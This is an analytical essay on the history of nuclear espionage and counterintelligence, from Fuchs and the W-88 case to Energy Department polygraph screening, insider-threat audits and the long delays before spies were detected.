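The Soviet Union's first reactor for producing plutonium in quantity started up only in June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet nuclear test. Historians who think the plutonium supply determined the date of the test give Fuchs less credit than those who think that, without his information, the designers would still have been struggling with implosion when the plutonium was ready.

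Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet weapons designer, recalled after the Cold War that besides copying the American bomb, his team had developed its own, which was about half as heavy and twice as powerful. The Soviets tested it in 1951, two years after the copy, which suggests that copying saved them about two years. But the team had studied the American design while working on its own, so a team without any stolen information might have needed longer.

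### Did Fuchs give away the hydrogen bomb?

In spring 1946 Fuchs attended a conference at Los Alamos on the "Super", the hydrogen bomb design of the time. The conference report described the design as "workable" on the whole, according to the Nuclear Museum. Calculations in 1950 indicated that it was not, because the fuel would probably not keep burning. American work on the hydrogen bomb had nearly stopped between 1946 and 1950, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find an approach that worked until early 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest. An accurate report from Fuchs could therefore have misled Soviet scientists. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) disputes the common belief that he gave them useful hydrogen bomb secrets.

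The case that Fuchs helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb program rests on a 1946 proposal he made with the mathematician John von Neumann. They suggested using the radiation from an atomic bomb to help compress and ignite the fuel, which is related to the method that eventually worked. The Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov disclosed in 1996 that Fuchs had passed this idea to Soviet intelligence in 1948. Soviet designers seem to have missed its significance for years, and they did not test a two-stage bomb until 1955. The idea helped them only if they remembered it when they found the solution, rather than working it out afresh, and their files may not show which happened.

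### The Walpole assessment of 1999

The American government assessed the Chinese case more formally. At the end of 1998 the Cox Committee recommended a comprehensive study of the damage. In February 1999 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, put Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programmes, in charge of the study. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Walpole's team included intelligence analysts, the FBI and weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

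Without a known spy, the team had to start with the third step, analysing China's weapons programme and looking for places where American information had played a part. Walpole told his team to distinguish what they knew, what they didn't know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. This was sensible after the W-88 investigation, when the FBI had received the analysts' suspicions as if they were the experts' findings.

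Tenet released the unclassified results on 21 April. *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* said that China had obtained secret weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs. China had at least basic design information on several American re-entry vehicles, including the one for the W-88. There was not yet any apparent modernisation of China's deployed missiles.

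Walpole's team attributed China's progress to espionage, contact with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified American information and China's own work, but concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined." The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* (1999) quoted a senior intelligence official as saying of the espionage itself, "We can't determine how much they got."

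Better records would not have solved the problem, because the sources can depend on each other. Suppose a stolen measurement saves designers three years, but only if they have also read the published physics that explains it. Losing either source would lose all three years, so an assessor who credits each source with the time that would have been lost without it would count six years saved instead of three.

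Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a panel independent of Walpole's team that reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. Its members included Richard Kerr, who had reviewed the Chinese document for the CIA in 1997, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel warned that the agencies had too few analysts and linguists with the right skills and had pulled people off other work to do the assessment. It also thought such losses mattered more than before, because the American research that had generally kept the country ahead of anyone using its secrets had declined.

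### The Cox Committee and the Stanford critique

The Cox Committee's *Cox Report Overview* (1999), published five weeks after the assessment, made much stronger claims. It stated that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own" and that China had "leaped, in a handful of years" from 1950s designs to modern ones. It also stated that, without the theft, China would have found it "virtually impossible" to make and successfully test small warheads before it stopped testing in 1996.

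That last claim is about what China would have done on its own. Walpole's team, which included weapons designers, had not claimed to know even how much China took. The Cox Committee mentioned that China also used publications and meetings with American scientists, but it did not estimate how far China could have got with them. The long Chinese design effort that Hui Zhang later described makes "virtually impossible" hard to defend.

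The most detailed reply at the time was *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique from Stanford University. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had consulted for Los Alamos during the war, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. He thought the Cox Committee should have answered what China had obtained beyond what was already public, whether it was enough to field new designs without testing, and how such weapons would affect American security. He found no evidence tracing any Chinese weapon to an American secret, and "no way to judge" how much theft, publications or Chinese work would contribute to a new generation of weapons.

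Panofsky's argument about testing is less convincing. He thought China was very unlikely to put a new warhead on its DF-31 missile because it had promised to stop testing. But if China had already tested a suitable warhead by 1996, as the committee believed and Zhang's account suggests, the promise would not have prevented it from putting that warhead on the missile.

The critics also had ties to the laboratories that the committee blamed. Michael May, who edited the critique, was a former director of Livermore, and one of the four authors worked there. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nicholas Rostow, a former deputy staff director of the committee, replied that the committee's important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. If so, outsiders must take those findings on trust. Walpole's team and Jeremiah's panel also had access to highly classified information,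 and they reached a more cautious conclusion.

In June 1999, a presidential advisory panel under former senator Warren Rudman considered the April assessment the most accurate. It rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that China had nearly duplicated the W-88.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as damage. President Clinton said in April 1999 that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in fifteen years. He was talking about missiles in service, while the committee was mainly talking about knowledge that China might use later, so both could have been right. Garwin thought the information let China do little that it needed to do and could not have done otherwise. He suggested that the obstacles to a small modern warhead might lie less in the two explosive stages than in the electronics, the fuzes and the storage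 of tritium gas. If so, China faced the same kind of problem as the Soviet Union had with plutonium, and a stolen design would have saved it little time until it had solved those other problems.

In April 1984, before the W-88 document surfaced, the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would develop more compact and reliable warheads by the 1990s. According to the National Security Archive's *DIA Scoops Cox Report* (1999), the forecast assumed that China would benefit from both open contacts and covert acquisition. It therefore doesn't show what analysts would have expected from China without espionage, so it can't separate China's own progress from the effects of theft.

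### Why assessors assume the worst

In its 1951 study, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked Pontecorvo as the second most damaging of four men, although it admitted that he might never have spied before he fled. It assumed that the Soviets now knew everything he knew. Nunn May had claimed that most of what he gave away was soon published anyway, but the committee thought it prudent to assume that he had told the Soviets nearly everything important he knew.

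Treating everything a spy might have seen as lost makes sense for people who have to protect what is left. Suppose changing a military plan does 1 unit of harm, and continuing to use it does 50 units if the enemy has it. Changing the plan is the better choice whenever the chance that the enemy has it is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. An official who treats the plan as lost at a probability of 3 per cent is therefore acting sensibly, but a historian who later writes that the enemy had it will probably be wrong.

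The overestimate grows with each step at which an assessor assumes the worst. Suppose, using invented proportions, that a spy could reach 100 secrets. He passes on half of them, and 80 per cent of those arrive intact. Half of these are new to the recipient, and 30 per cent of the new ones concern a problem that is holding the recipient up. That leaves 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6 secrets that saved time, where a worst-case assessment would count 100. Losing six important secrets can still do great harm, but a list of what a spy could reach will nearly always exaggerate what the other side gained.

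Readers can easily miss that an estimate was meant as a precaution. Norm Dicks, a member of the Cox Committee, said its report had a "worst-case" flavour, but the report's overview presents many of its conclusions as fact. British ministers were more careful in June 1951, when a member of Parliament asked for an official account of what the atomic spies had known and what Moscow had learned. The Prime Minister replied that the second part would be only what the government imagined, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

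Worst-case assumptions can also influence policy before anyone has checked them. A paper on the hydrogen bomb in State Department files argued that Washington had to assume the Soviets might have made as much progress as the Americans. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. According to the White House, he had not yet heard about Fuchs. Six weeks later, with the case in the newspapers, he ordered an all-out programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article concludes that the revelations definitely influenced the second decision. Nobody in Washington could have known then whether Fuchs's information about the Super had helped the Soviets or misled them.

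## Did the reforms after 1998 improve detection?

President Clinton ordered the first reforms on 11 February 1998, a year before the public heard about the W-88 case. Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61) gave the Department of Energy a new counterintelligence office, whose head reported directly to the energy secretary. Congress and the department added more measures after newspapers reported the case, but only some of them could reveal that secrets had leaked.

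| Reform | Began | What it could help to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence office under PDD-61 | 1998 | Employees working for a foreign state |
| Polygraph screening | 1999 | Employees who lie about espionage |
| Tighter control of networks and removable media | 1999 | Copying of files |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 2000 | Nothing by itself |
| Counterintelligence Reform Act | 2000 | Nothing by itself, but it made suspects easier to watch |
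| Insider Threat Program | 2014 | Warning signs scattered among several offices |

### New offices and new laws

According to the Arms Control Association, the President asked Warren Rudman's panel in 1999 to examine security at the laboratories, including what the Energy Department had done under the 1998 directive. The panel praised the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, for his resolve but doubted the administration's claim that the problem was under control. Government Executive's *President's panel blasts DOE 'insolence' on security* (1999) reports that the panel accused department officials of waiting out earlier drives for reform. For example, a task force had drawn up a careful list of recommendations in December 1990, but a new administration arrived two years later with other priorities.

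The Congressional Research Service notes that Rudman's panel called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and wanted a semi-autonomous or independent agency to oversee nuclear weapons. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration. This reorganization disrupted the counterintelligence office set up two years earlier. Edward Curran, the FBI veteran who ran that office, expected to keep a say in policy but lose his authority over the laboratories' counterintelligence chiefs, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000).

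The department and the new agency ended up with separate counterintelligence programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Counterintelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* describes a long dispute about whether to reunite them. The department eventually did, then merged the combined programme with its foreign intelligence office. The Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* reports that some observers feared the two mergers had weakened counterintelligence.

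The Counterintelligence Reform Act of 2000, which Congress wrote with Wen Ho Lee's case in mind, included two changes that help only after someone has become a suspect. It allowed judges to consider a suspect's past activities when deciding whether to allow surveillance, because Justice Department lawyers had thought the evidence against Lee was too old. It also required the FBI and the suspect's employer to put their views in writing before leaving him in his job during an investigation.

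Richardson halted work at the laboratories several times in the spring of 1999 for security and computer training. From 2004 the department began moving classified work to computers without removable disks. This mainly prevents theft, but it also helps detection, because a thief has to send files through a logged channel. The department's inspectors had reported in 1994 that nothing stopped people at Los Alamos from moving classified files to unclassified computers. Redmond's panel says nobody acted on the warning, although the laboratory split its storage system in January 1995.

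### What Redmond's panel found in 2000

Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, led a small team that visited the department and its three weapons laboratories for the House intelligence committee. The team found the most progress in Curran's ability to investigate possible spies. It also admired his annual inspections, for which he had hired a dozen retired officers from the FBI, CIA and military intelligence.

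The team ignored the department's own progress figures because officials counted a measure as "implemented" once they had issued the instruction. In September 1999, for example, officials claimed to have implemented a recommendation that counterintelligence staff contact every employee who had met people from sensitive countries. Laboratory staff knew about the recommendation but had not yet carried it out.

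Redmond's team was especially worried about scattered information. After investigators expose a spy, they often learn that several people had noticed different warning signs but nobody had put them together. At the laboratories, security and counterintelligence staff shared information mainly through personal acquaintance, so the sharing could stop when one person retired. The department's field offices in Albuquerque and Oakland refused to share relevant information from personnel files, and they didn't tell the counterintelligence staff when an employee lost his security clearance.

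Computers were an even bigger problem. Several thousand system administrators had very wide access, and employees sent tens of thousands of e-mails out of the laboratories every day. Some laboratories had begun to search e-mails for suspicious words, but the team thought it was too early to judge the results. The summaries of computer intrusions that reached headquarters were too vague to analyse.

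### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

In March 1999 the Department of Energy began using polygraphs to screen about 800 people in high-risk programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Before then it had used them only to investigate particular incidents. A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions and looks for stronger reactions to the important questions than to comparison questions.

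Polygraph screening is difficult because nearly everyone who takes the test is innocent. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council study, illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research gave reason to expect. This means roughly that if an examiner tested one liar and one truthful person chosen at random, the liar would have the more suspicious result nine times out of ten.

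The examiner still has to decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. The council calculated the results for two such thresholds, and the last row here is derived from its figures.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
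| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the lower threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people, about 200 innocent ones for every spy. If each case took one agent a month, clearing them all would take 134 years of work. The higher threshold would make the workload manageable, but eight of the ten spies would pass. It would classify more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

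This is the *base-rate problem*. When spies are very rare, most people who fail even a fairly accurate test are innocent. As with the W-88 suspects, the same evidence implies a much higher chance of guilt when the list of suspects is short. At the lower threshold, a spy is 5 times as likely to fail as an innocent person. If investigators know that one of ten people took a document, failing the test raises a person's chance of being the culprit from 10 per cent to 36 per cent (5/14).

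Questions about a particular incident are also clearer than general screening questions. An employee knows whether he took a file home yesterday, but he may be unsure whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, so real screening is almost certainly less accurate than those studies found. A trained spy may also be able to control his reactions.

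The American Polygraph Association cites studies that found accuracy between 80 and 98 per cent, and argues that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce real conditions. If a test were right 98 per cent of the time for both spies and innocent people, it would catch nearly all ten spies and wrongly accuse about 200 others. Investigating 210 people to find ten spies might well be worthwhile. But the council found only one field study of actual screening, which was flawed and suggested lower accuracy.

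Passing a polygraph is only weak evidence that someone is not a spy. When the threshold is set so that few innocent people fail, passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. The council warned that officials who trusted the polygraph too much might relax other precautions.

Still, the council thought screening could deter spying and prompt some people to confess, because both effects depend on what employees believe about the machine. That makes its conclusion easier to reconcile with that of Redmond's panel, which called the polygraph essential to counterintelligence but expected many false alarms. However, scientists at Sandia wrote a paper against the polygraph, and employees at Livermore wore buttons that read "JUST SAY NO TO THE POLYGRAPH."

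### How the department cut back screening

The number of people to be tested changed repeatedly. In August 1999 the department proposed raising it from 800 to 3,000, and that autumn Congress ordered tests for 13,000. In December Richardson said 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the next year. By a later estimate, more than 20,000 people were subject to testing.

In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the programme in the light of the council's forthcoming findings. The department took until October 2006 to end screening without specific cause. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service, it has required a test on any of five grounds:

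- a counterintelligence evaluation suggests, for example, secret contact with a foreign power
- another agency requires a test for joint work
- another agency asks for one before an employee joins it
- the department selects the employee for a random evaluation
- the department is investigating a particular incident

This reduced the number of people covered to between 2,000 and 2,500. The department also said it would not withdraw anyone's access solely because of a polygraph result.

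Testing fewer people reduces the number of innocent employees who fail, but it does not make each result more reliable. If one employee in a thousand is a spy, the lower threshold would wrongly fail about 3,200 people out of 20,000, or 400 out of 2,500. In both groups, only about one in 200 of those who fail would be a spy. That proportion improves only when the department has a reason to test a particular person. If an evaluation has already raised the chance that someone is a spy to 2 per cent, failing the test raises it to about 9 per cent. Random testing still screens people without prior suspicion, so its main value is probably as a deterrent.

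### Audits of the insider-threat programme

In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked classified information, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up programmes against threats from their own staff. The Department of Energy created its Insider Threat Program in 2014. The program's central office, the Analysis and Referral Center, was supposed to combine reports from security, personnel, computing and counterintelligence staff. Redmond's panel had asked for much the same thing in 2000.

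The most thorough public audit is *Nuclear Security* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that the department had not met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards. One unmet standard required the department to monitor what users do on every classified network. Officials could not say how much of this work was left because they had not counted all their stand-alone classified networks.

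The Energy Department had paid NASA to help improve the programme. In 2015 NASA identified 18 risks and challenges, and in 2021 it found 16 of them unresolved. NASA ended the arrangement early. Department officials had told NASA that they didn't need written procedures because the staff knew what to do, and that more documentation could lead to more accountability.

Two months before GAO published its audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) concluded that the department was not operating a single, central office. Local working groups did not consistently send the centre information, partly because some contractors feared losing their contracts. The senior official responsible for the programme lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence area where the centre worked and had no classified e-mail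 account. He relied on the centre's deputy director to tell him about the most serious cases. Information was similarly divided at Los Alamos in 1994, when one investigator had seen a computer alert about Lee but the FBI agents asking about him had not.

In December 2024 the department rewrote the order that governs the programme and made the centre answerable to the senior official. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. It closed one because the department had resumed its annual reports, and four mainly because of the order's new wording, although Redmond's panel had shown that the work done can fall far short of what an instruction requires. The other two, on tracking reviewers' findings and giving the programme enough resources, remained partly open.

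Resources may be hard to find. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reports that the department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, but does not give the number who worked in counterintelligence. Other controls also have gaps. The department has banned employees from joining talent-recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments since 2020, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found uneven compliance with the rules on such activities. Exchange Monitor reports that 44 of 63 recommendations made in 2024 about unclassified computers remained open in 2025, including some on access and continuous monitoring.

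Auditors can establish that a control is missing, but they cannot easily tell whether an existing one would catch a spy. In 2017 the department recorded about 250 security incidents involving insiders and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system, and a programme that detects these may still miss someone who steals secrets and takes care to hide it.

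### How later cases came to light

In 2003, five years after PDD-61, Livermore learned through an FBI inquiry of a problem with one of its counterintelligence officials, William Cleveland. He had been Tiger Trap's lead agent and had a relationship with Katrina Leung, the informant who had allegedly told China about Tiger Trap. The FBI arrested Leung that April, along with James Smith, the retired agent who had handled her. Livermore placed Cleveland on leave and he resigned, but prosecutors did not charge him. The laboratory said the FBI had given it no information that any of its secrets had leaked.

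Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked as a physicist at Los Alamos until 1988. In March 2008 he began talking to an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official, and he later supplied a 132-page coded document about developing nuclear weapons for Venezuela. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a five-year sentence in 2015. Prosecutors did not allege that Venezuela had sought or received any secrets. The undercover operation therefore revealed what he was willing to do before a foreign government could benefit. Monitoring the laboratory's computers could not have caught him, because he had left twenty years earlier and could work from memory.

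Jonathan Toebbe was a Navy engineer in the naval reactors programme, which the Navy and the Energy Department run jointly. In April 2020 he mailed a sample of secret documents about submarine reactors to a foreign government and offered to sell more. That government gave the package to the FBI in December. FBI agents then posed as its representatives, paid him in cryptocurrency and collected memory cards he had hidden in objects such as a peanut butter sandwich. They arrested him and his wife Diana in October 2021, and both received long prison sentences.

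According to the FBI's affidavit, Toebbe wrote that he had gathered the papers over several years and carried them past security a few pages at a time. He added that he had been trained to recognize the warning signs of an insider threat and had made sure not to show any. The evidence against him came from the foreign side, as it had with the Soviet cables and the Chinese document. It reached the United States within nine months of his offer only because the government he approached chose to help.

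### Why counting cases does not measure detection

If N people steal secrets and investigators detect a share p of them, the number of known cases is

D = N × p.

The number of known cases doesn't by itself show whether detection improved, because three known cases could be all that occurred or only a tenth of them. An increase might mean better detection or more theft, and a decrease might mean that the reforms had deterred people or that thieves had become more careful. The number of people caught also depends partly on how many undercover operations the FBI runs.

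Recent years also look better than they should, because some thefts have not been discovered yet. Suppose there are ten thefts in each of two periods, and investigators have a 5 per cent chance of discovering each one in any given year. After 25 years they will have found about seven of the ten, but after five years only about two. Someone comparing the two periods would see a sharp fall in espionage even though the number of thefts was the same.

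To measure p, the department needs to know how many attempts there were. It could ask trusted employees to try to remove marked dummy files, then record how many attempts security staff noticed and how quickly. Its oversight office was already staging mock attacks on the laboratories' computers in 2000. If staff caught 14 of 20 attempts, the estimate would be 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 88 per cent. Reliably showing an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent would take about 300 attempts before the change and 300 after it. The tests would also cover only the methods the testers thought of.

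Real spy cases can also test the department's controls. When a defector, an archive or a foreign government reveals a compromise, investigators can check whether the controls had already flagged the person responsible. The share already flagged is a rough estimate of p, provided outside sources are as likely to reveal the spies the controls missed as the ones they flagged. There would be few such cases, and some would come to light decades late.

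## Why did most compromises surface years late?

The table shows how long detection took in eleven known cases, though known cases can't show what share of thefts investigators detect. Each lag runs from the start of the compromise to when the victim first recognised evidence of it. An asterisk marks an uncertain or disputed date.

| Case | Compromise began | First recognised sign | Person identified | Public learned | Detection route | Lag (years) |
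|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1942* | 1947–49* | 1949 | 1950 | Cables | 5–7 |
| Theodore Hall | 1944 | 1949 or 1950* | 1949 or 1950* | 1995 | Cables | 5–6 |
| Julius Rosenberg | By 1944* | 1947 | 1950 | 1950 | Cables | 3 or more |
| Alan Nunn May | 1942–45* | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 | Defector | 0–3 |
| Melita Norwood | By 1945* | 1965 | 1966 | 1999 | Tip of unknown origin, then cables | 20 or more |
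| Oscar Seborer | 1944–46* | 1954 | 1955 | 2019 | FBI informant | 8–10 |
| Livermore neutron bomb data | Late 1970s to early 1980s* | By 1982* | Suspect by 1982* | 1990 | Not public | 0–5 |
| Peter Lee | 1985 | 1990 or 1991* | 1997 | 1997 | Not public | 5–6 |
| W-88 data | 1984–88* | 1995 | Never | 1999 | Nuclear tests and a document | 7–11 |
| Wen Ho Lee's tapes | 1993 | 1999 | 1999 | 1999 | Computer records | 6 |
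| Jonathan Toebbe | 2020* | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | Foreign government | Under 1 |

The Livermore dates are the least certain. Specter (2001), in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, suggests that the FBI already had the suspect under surveillance when Wen Ho Lee telephoned him in December 1982, which supports the earlier start date for the FBI's inquiry. Toebbe's lag is measured from his offer in April 2020, not from the years in which he collected the papers. The table omits George Koval because the public record doesn't date his thefts, or the FBI's first suspicion of him, precisely enough.

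The median lag is between five and six years, whichever end of the ranges one uses. The public learned of the case a median of about four years after the first sign. Only the cables account for enough cases to calculate a separate median, which is also between five and six years. Adding Norwood would hardly change it. The W-88 data and Toebbe's parcel both came to light because somebody handed over papers, but the first took at least seven years and the second eight months, so an average of the two would mean little.

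### Which explanations fit the dates?

The victim did not notice anything missing in any of the eleven cases. That explains why nobody raised the alarm immediately, but it can't explain why one compromise surfaced in under a year and another took over twenty, because it was true of both.

In at least eight cases the decisive evidence came from the spy's associates or from the country that received the secrets or the offer. This doesn't fully explain the delays either, because investigators learned of two of the eight, Nunn May and Toebbe, very quickly. The delay depended on how soon somebody brought the evidence over and whether the country spied on could read it. The US Army had copies of the telegrams about Fuchs and Hall soon after Soviet officers sent them. By the time codebreakers could read them, as OSTI points out, the messages were several years old, and many of the spies in them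 were presumably still at work.

The years it may take to test a stolen design explain late detection in at most one case, the W-88. Even there, the weapons designers might not have agreed that espionage had occurred without the Chinese document. Igor Gouzenko revealed Soviet atomic spying four years before the first Soviet test, and the FBI had identified its Livermore suspect about six years before China's successful neutron bomb test of 1988.

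Wen Ho Lee's tapes went undiscovered for years almost entirely because nobody read the records. A computer program flagged his transfers in August 1993, so they could have been discovered in less than a year. In the W-88 case, the lack of travel and visitor records mainly hampered the search for a culprit. Better records would have revealed the loss sooner only if somebody had already been looking for one.

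Secrecy between agencies also did most of its harm after the first sign of a compromise. The Army kept Venona from the FBI for about nine months after Meredith Gardner read the list of atomic scientists, and the FBI's New Mexico office didn't receive the Chinese document until 1999. These delays aren't part of the detection lag, because somebody in the government already knew, but they gave spies more time and made them harder to identify.

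### Peter Lee

Peter Lee was a physicist who worked at Livermore from 1976 to 1984, at Los Alamos until 1991, and then at the defence contractor TRW. His case involved no publicly known telegram, defector or computer log. On 9 January 1985 he met a Chinese weapons scientist, Chen Nengkuan, in a Beijing hotel room. Chen said he had classified questions and Lee could answer them just by moving his head. Chen drew a hohlraum, a device that scientists use with lasers to imitate a small thermonuclear explosion, and Lee answered. The next day Lee spent two hours drawing diagrams and taking questions from a group that included Yu Min, China's leading weapons theorist.

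No inventory or computer log could have recorded Lee's nod, but the FBI was investigating him by 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service, or by about 1991 if Specter is right that the inquiry took six years. The reason for its suspicion is still secret. The prosecutor said he had instructions to drop the case if certain sensitive evidence was likely to come out, which suggests that the government was protecting a source, as it had protected Venona. The source was apparently a good one, since the FBI already knew much of what Lee eventually confessed.

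The FBI got its confession after Lee told a lie that it could check. In May 1997 he lectured in China on using radar to detect the wakes of ships, which can be used against submarines. He told TRW that it was a pleasure trip and that he had paid for it himself. After the FBI questioned him that August, he e-mailed a Chinese official to ask for receipts showing that he had paid in cash. Agents monitoring his messages concluded that the receipts were false. On 7 October he failed a polygraph test, and when agents told him, he confessed on video.

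The twelve years between the hotel room and Lee's confession weakened the case in court. The government had declassified the laser work in the meantime, and a Justice Department lawyer said the department had never used its most serious espionage charge over a secret that was declassified before anyone discovered the crime. He also doubted that the information was very important. Experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, and wrote that Lee had given China's weapons programme "significant material assistance". A judge sentenced Lee to a year in a halfway house, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine.

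The second consequence was another compromise. While Lee was under suspicion, he worked on a British-American radar project that cost more than $100 million, and nobody told its Pentagon sponsors that he was a suspect. The FBI had some reason to stay silent, because a sudden change in his duties might have alerted him. But its silence risked letting him pass on something new, and he described some of the radar work in his 1997 lectures.

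### Katrina Leung

A foreign service with a source among the investigators can learn which of its spies are in danger. William Weisband and Kim Philby were such sources for Moscow on Venona. In the Chinese cases, suspicion fell on Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman whom the FBI had paid $1.7 million as an informant.

The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1991 Cleveland, then an FBI agent in San Francisco, warned Katrina Leung's handler, Smith, about her alleged contacts with China's Ministry of State Security. Both men were having affairs with her. FBI officials met in Washington that year to discuss whether she was working for both sides, but she and Smith were not arrested until 2003. Investigators reportedly found a secret FBI memo and a telephone list connected with the Peter Lee case in her house. The FBI then reviewed its Chinese cases since 1991 for possible damage,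 including the Livermore, Peter Lee and W-88 investigations.

How much she told China remains unclear. An FBI counterintelligence agent in Los Angeles said there was no evidence of any compromise beyond the charges, and prosecutors never charged her with passing documents to Chinese intelligence. In January 2005 a judge dismissed the case because Smith's plea agreement prevented him from sharing information with her lawyers. She pleaded guilty to lesser offences that December and received three years' probation.

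Even if every allegation against Leung is true, her actions don't explain the lags in the table. She allegedly told China about the Livermore inquiry in 1990, at least seven years after the FBI had a suspect. The first evidence about the W-88 came from analysts of Chinese tests and from the walk-in, not from the FBI's Los Angeles office. A leak from the FBI could have led a suspect to destroy evidence or stop spying, but it could not have delayed evidence the FBI had yet to receive. It could also have helped China protect spies who have never been found, but they would not be in the table.

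### What the fast detections had in common

Nunn May and Toebbe came to light within months because someone on the receiving side chose to expose them. Gouzenko and the government Toebbe approached supplied papers that investigators could read immediately. The spies were also still within reach, so the police could question Nunn May and the FBI could pose as Toebbe's buyers. The Livermore case may have surfaced just as quickly, but people outside the government don't know how it began, so they can't say why.

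Cases outside the nuclear programme suggest that American spies can also be caught early by watching the places where sellers have to go. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, studied 139 Americans charged with spying. Since 1976, at least sixteen of them had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. The FBI intercepted each approach, met the seller, bought what he had and arrested him. This method would probably have missed Greenglass, who dealt with Soviet intelligence through his brother-in-law, and it would not have caught Peter Lee, who disclosed secrets in a Beijing hotel.

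### How long American spies lasted

Of the spies Taylor and Snow studied, 23 per cent of those detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38 per cent of those detected from 1978 on. Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Before then, courts sometimes rejected evidence from wiretaps that only the President or the Attorney General had approved, so the FBI was reluctant to use it. The Attorney General approved an average of 177 such taps a year between 1965 and 1974, while the court that the Act created approved about 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994.

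The timing fits, but the spies had also changed. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 Americans by when they began spying. It finds that many of those who started in the 1980s were young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. The increase in first-time arrests could therefore have come from clumsier spying rather than better surveillance. A surveillance order also requires a suspect, so the law was more likely to shorten the time from suspicion to arrest than the time before anyone suspected them.

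The last row of this table is calculated from Herbig's figures.

| Length of spying | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 year to just under 5 | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| 5 years or more, among those who passed something | 40% | 42% | 25% |

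The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37 to 18 per cent, which Herbig calls heartening. But the drop between the first two groups came entirely from interceptions at first contact. Spies who got past that point in the 1980s were about as likely to last five years as those who had started earlier. The later drop among such spies, to 25 per cent, may be real, but someone who began in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and the most successful spies of that period may still be undiscovered.

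These durations also differ from detection lags. Seborer had access to atomic secrets for about two years, but the FBI took at least eight to hear of him. A spy who stops early and keeps quiet can go undetected for a very long time.

### The spies nobody has caught

Every figure so far covers only spies who were detected. Wood and Wiskoff (1992) acknowledge in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, an earlier study in the same series as Herbig's, that nobody can count the others. Taylor and Snow include only people the government charged with spying, so they leave out even some spies it had identified. That rule excludes Weisband and would also exclude Hall and Seborer.

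This *selection bias* distorts the picture of what spies are like. Taylor and Snow were amazed by the "abject stupidity" of many of the spies they studied. One man told a stranger in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the stranger was an off-duty policeman. Another threw a package of classified papers over the wall of the Soviet embassy, where the staff took it for a bomb and called the fire department. Spies in general may not be so foolish, since foolish ones are easier to catch. Taylor and Snow worry that a careful spy would be very hard to find.

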